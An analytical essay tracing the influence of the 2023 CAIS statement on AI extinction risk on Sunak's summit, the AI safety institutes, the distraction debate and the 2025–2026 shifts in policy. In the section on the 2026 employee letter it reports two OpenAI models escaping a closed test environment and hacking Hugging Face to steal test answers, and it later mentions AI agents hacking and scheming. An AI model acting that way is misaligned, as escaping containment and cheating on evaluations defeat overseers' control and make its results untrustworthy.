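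These motives explain why Sunak wanted a summit on AI better than they explain why he chose to emphasise extreme risks. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose this emphasis because the G7 and other forums were already working on other AI issues, and he did not want to duplicate their work. The statement could have helped here by making extreme risks look like a respectable subject. But Clifford told MPs that the summit focused on safety because he expected companies to release models in 2024 with abilities that nobody could predict, trained at 10 to 100 times the cost of GPT-4, which was reportedly about $60 million.

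### Why leaders quoted it

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September. Sunak also quoted it in full on 26 October, a week before the summit, in a talk at the Royal Society in London published as the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023).

The quotations show that both speakers found the statement useful, but not that it changed their minds. The EU had been working on its AI law for about five years when von der Leyen spoke, so the statement can't have been the reason for it. ANSA (2023) reported that she recalled the experts' warning while calling for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The statement could have contributed to that newer proposal, but one would expect the Commission to propose a scientific panel anyway.

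Sunak made more use of the statement. He cited it after describing the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely, which he called the most unlikely and extreme case. He immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen. Then he argued that "when so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. He announced the AI Safety Institute a few minutes later.

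This argument depends on who signed the statement. Sunak did not claim to know that AI might cause extinction, and he didn't need to, because the people building it had said so in public. Three of them had given him similar warnings in private, but a prime minister can't easily justify public spending by reporting what businessmen told him in the Cabinet Room. He could quote the statement instead, which is the strongest reason to think it helped him.

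Sunak could quote the CAIS statement and still say in the same speech that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", because the statement commits nobody to any particular law. The pause letter would have been much less useful to him, since he would have had to explain why he was not ordering a pause. The vagueness that critics complained about made the CAIS statement more useful to a government that wanted to take the risk seriously without restricting the industry.

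Sunak had been borrowing the statement's language since June. On the day he announced the summit, he appeared to accept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war while warning against "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). The following week, someone at London Tech Week asked him whether he believed there was an existential risk. He spoke first about jobs and misuse, then about risks that "some would call existential" and others would rank alongside pandemics or nuclear war, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. Without the statement, Sunak would probably still have talked about extreme risks, but he would have had to describe them differently.

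### The British institute

The institute grew out of the taskforce that the government had funded in April, before the statement. In June ministers put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge and turned its work towards safety. They later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November they made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

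The same seems true of the companies' cooperation, without which the institute would have had little to test. TIME's sources said that Sunak got each of the three executives to agree at the May meeting to let his officials examine new models before release. He announced the deal in June as "early or priority access", and a small team in Downing Street only then tried to work out what the phrase meant. The officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, but the companies refused. The two sides settled on testing through an ordinary chat interface, and the companies promised not to keep logs of the tests.

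The statement may have given the government some leverage, because executives who had publicly compared their products to nuclear war would find it more embarrassing to refuse an inspection. But they had apparently agreed to inspections in principle before they went public, and when the government asked for something they minded giving up, they did not provide it.

The timing of the CAIS statement fits best with the turn towards safety, since Hogarth was appointed a few weeks after it. But Sunak and the executives had already said in their joint statement of 24 May that the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety". Hogarth had also signed the pause letter in March, so his concern was public well before the CAIS statement.

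The UK government would probably have created its AI Safety Institute without the statement. The ministerial foreword to the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), traces its origin to the release of ChatGPT, six months before the statement. It calls the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending heavily on science. The statement did become part of Sunak's public case for the institute, and may have made him readier to turn a temporary taskforce into a permanent body.

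### The American institute

The White House had its own programme. Its research plan, which mentioned existential risk, came out in May 2023, a week before the statement. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised President Biden to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of models more advanced than any then existing to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Two days later, at Bletchley, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the American AI safety institute.

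The July promises and the order came after the statement, so it could have influenced them, but the administration's priorities make a large influence unlikely. ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's warnings about catastrophe with the White House's focus on bias, lost jobs and national security. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Vice-President Kamala Harris made clear that Washington was focused on practical measures, though she did not dismiss existential risk entirely.

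The summit probably did affect when the United States announced its institute. Martin suggested that the British initiative could be seen as a "forcing function" on American policy, a deadline that made officials finish what they were doing. Others saw the American announcements as an attempt to upstage the summit. Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the United States "definitely cut across the summit". On either reading, Bletchley gave Raimondo a reason to announce an institute that week. The statement contributed at most indirectly, through whatever small part it had in bringing about the summit.

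The statement is even more distantly connected to the later institutes. By 2026, according to the New York Times, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar bodies, and the British institute had served as a template. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year.

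## Did the attention last, and did it crowd out other AI harms?

Many of the statement's loudest critics in 2023 worked on harms that AI was already causing, through biased decisions, surveillance or the exploitation of workers. They complained that the statement drew attention away from these harms and served the companies whose chief executives had signed it.

### Who gained from it?

An executive who warns that his product could end humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. He may gain from regulation too, since a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a small one out of business. Two weeks before signing the statement, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. That October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid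 competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

This may well describe some of the executives, but it explains little about the other signatories. Most of the professors who signed had no AI product to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google. The statement also didn't call for any particular law, so a company that wanted one gained at most some goodwill by signing.

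Some people who dismissed the warning also had commercial interests. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, worried that "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" would crowd out more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. Both men's companies had reason to fear strict AI rules, so commercial interests don't settle which side was right.

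*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that critics still accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the risk to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, could answer that charge in a way no chief executive could in 2023. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his shares in the company vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

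### The charge of distraction

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said in June 2023 that people were using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. In March, Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and three co-authors had made a similar complaint about the pause letter. They thought it steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds and away from exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. A June editorial in the journal Nature concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

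*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in Noema in July 2023, explains how concern about extinction could displace concern about other AI harms, which most critics asserted without explaining. The essay opens with the CAIS statement and takes its phrase "global priority" literally. It argues that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Attention is also limited, and it tends to concentrate on one issue because people take cues from one another about what deserves it. Prioritizing extinction risk would therefore take time and money from workers' rights, privacy and cybersecurity, and perhaps from climate change.

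They also argued that rules written with superintelligence in mind could do harm elsewhere. Limits on releasing models openly, for instance, might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but they could also make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies. They did not want research on extinction to stop, and they granted that talk of rogue AI might at least interest policymakers in safety. They compared the risk to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is so unlikely that the world spends little on it. Their argument depends heavily on that comparison, because someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten would accept everything they say about finite attention and conclude that far more of it should go to extinction risk.

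Critics who said that extinction had hijacked the debate were acknowledging that the warnings had influence. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, wrote that such claims were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI. These critics' accounts are useful evidence because they had no wish to flatter CAIS. But campaigners have reasons to describe a rival cause as powerful, and most of these critics were objecting to several months of alarm, of which the statement was only one part.

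Dan Hendrycks replied on the day of the launch that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks also needed attention, and that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" Richards and colleagues rejected this kind of reply in their essay, arguing that institutions don't have enough attention to make everything a priority, but neither side had offered any data.

### Looking for displacement

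Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States but including 1,500 in Britain, for three online experiments between February and June 2024. One group saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

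Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. If reading about extinction risk distracts people from present harms, participants who had just read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

On the whole, the extinction headlines did not crowd out concern about present harms. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose slightly, though in the third experiment that rise was too small to distinguish from chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

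In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. It disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi measured it again in the third experiment, with more American participants.

The experiments make it seem unlikely that frightening headlines distract readers from present harms. But participants could rate every harm as serious, whereas Richards and colleagues were worried about people who have to choose, such as a minister who can introduce only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, similarly notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

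In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who leans towards the extinction camp looked in Google search data for signs that existential risk had drawn attention away from other AI harms. Searches for nearly everything connected with AI rose that spring, so searches for two topics could rise together even if one was taking attention from the other. The researcher therefore assumed that general interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and other topics, such as copyright, and estimated how much searches for existential risk affected searches for each other topic after allowing for that general interest.

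For most topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The clearest drop was for copyright. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies, interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. These are weak effects, since a rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average week only to about the 62nd percentile. The researcher admitted that the model was not accurate, because it left out other things that could drive both kinds of search, and called the results weak evidence. They are even weaker evidence about the statement's effect, because the model covers interest in existential risk from any source.

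Some critics, including Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction would divert money and lawmakers' attention from other AI harms. The Ford Foundation granted the League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most advanced models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

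The Bletchley summit fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers' reason, that other forums already covered those subjects, may be sound, but the summit still gave them less time. By February 2024, a House of Lords committee had found fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

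There are signs that extinction risk crowded out other AI harms at one summit, but few in public opinion, grants or American policy. Extinction risk also did not keep the attention it had supposedly taken. The researcher remarked that if anyone had lost ground since the spring, it was AI safety advocates, because searches for existential risk had fallen back towards their usual level.

### The turn of 2025

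Governments' tone changed more slowly than search traffic, but it changed a great deal. In February 2025 France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley and called it the AI Action Summit. J. D. Vance, the new American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June America's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

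David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said in August that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, and in October he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Critics on the left had made the same accusation against AI companies in 2023.

In December 2023, CAIS announced that extinction risk was "firmly within the Overton window". But in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed the subject of AI safety in front of world leaders, without obvious political damage. There was less policy to reverse, because Rishi Sunak had ruled out a rush to regulate in the same speech in which he quoted the statement. Americans' concern about AI ending the human race dipped in March 2025 but had recovered by June.

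The turn also provides a rough test of the distraction theory. If the two causes had been competing for a fixed amount of official attention, concern about bias should have gained when extinction went out of favour, but both lost support. On his first day in office Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which contained both the reporting rules for advanced models and the protections against discrimination, though a government hostile to regulation of any kind is a special case. When Britain renamed its institute, ministers said that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias.

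### The return of the subject

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. CAIS, an interested party, presented the statement as building on earlier open letters, including its own. The new statement's introduction supports that view, since the organisers used two phrases from CAIS's 2023 introduction, describing their text as a "succinct statement" meant to create "common knowledge".

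Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed the new statement, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 one, did not. Like the pause letter, it called for something they were unwilling to agree to.

Employees of AI companies organised the next appeal. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them published "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

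The letter does not refer to the 2023 statement, and neither do the 70 comments from signatories in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list made on launch day. The commenters wrote about how fast models were improving and about AI systems that might soon design their own successors. Some mentioned an incident OpenAI had just disclosed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

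David Krueger came up with the idea of a one-sentence statement in 2023. When Nolan asked him about the new letter, he guessed that many signatories felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to", and he talked about self-improving AI.

The letter's organisers also left out the word "extinction", writing instead of a risk that AI's capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a deliberate and sensible choice, because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, Nate Soares, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The omission, three years after the 2023 statement, is some evidence that the statement had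 not made "extinction" an easy word for people in the industry to sign, but the two texts had different purposes. The 2023 organisers wanted the word out in public, while the 2026 organisers wanted help from an administration that had spent a year mocking "doomers".

The idea of common knowledge did reappear. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A Google engineer, Jeff Klingner, made the same point about laboratories in China and the United States. Neither credited CAIS, and game theorists were using the term decades before 2023, so these comments show at most that the reasoning behind the earlier statement was now familiar inside the companies.

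Coxon, who had signed the July letter, announced his resignation six weeks later. His post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention surged after the post, and that the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

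Coxon also gave recent reasons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he was worried about self-improving AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, noted that he had cited recent cases of AI systems getting into outside computers. Legislators had begun to react to the same events before he resigned. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called reports of hacking and scheming by AI agents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

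Lichtenberg asks why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. Among the earlier ones he lists Hinton's departure from Google, two later rounds of resignations and the July letter, but not the CAIS statement, although three rival chief executives had signed it. He thinks the audience had changed. In early 2026 most Americans turned against building data centres, which they associated with higher electricity bills, so a warning about AI companies reached people who already distrusted them. He also suggests that the warning spread through an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, which leads more of them to repeat it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and quite arbitrary events can start it.

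He also writes that, until then, the claim that AI could cause extinction had been "mostly outside" the range of what politicians could safely say. He overlooks Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, who had both quoted the statement in major speeches in 2023. His description is more accurate for Washington, but it is hard to reconcile with what CAIS claimed that December.

The participants' silence about the statement in 2026 is only moderate evidence against its influence. People rarely cite whatever made a subject respectable, and Hubinger may have found it easier to give his estimate because so many eminent people had signed in 2023. But the participants explained themselves at length and consistently pointed to events in 2026.

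In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". But voters weren't necessarily thinking about extinction. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from shortly before Coxon's post in which 77% were worried about rising electricity rates and 64% did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing. A candidate could therefore win votes by promising to rein in AI companies without mentioning human survival.
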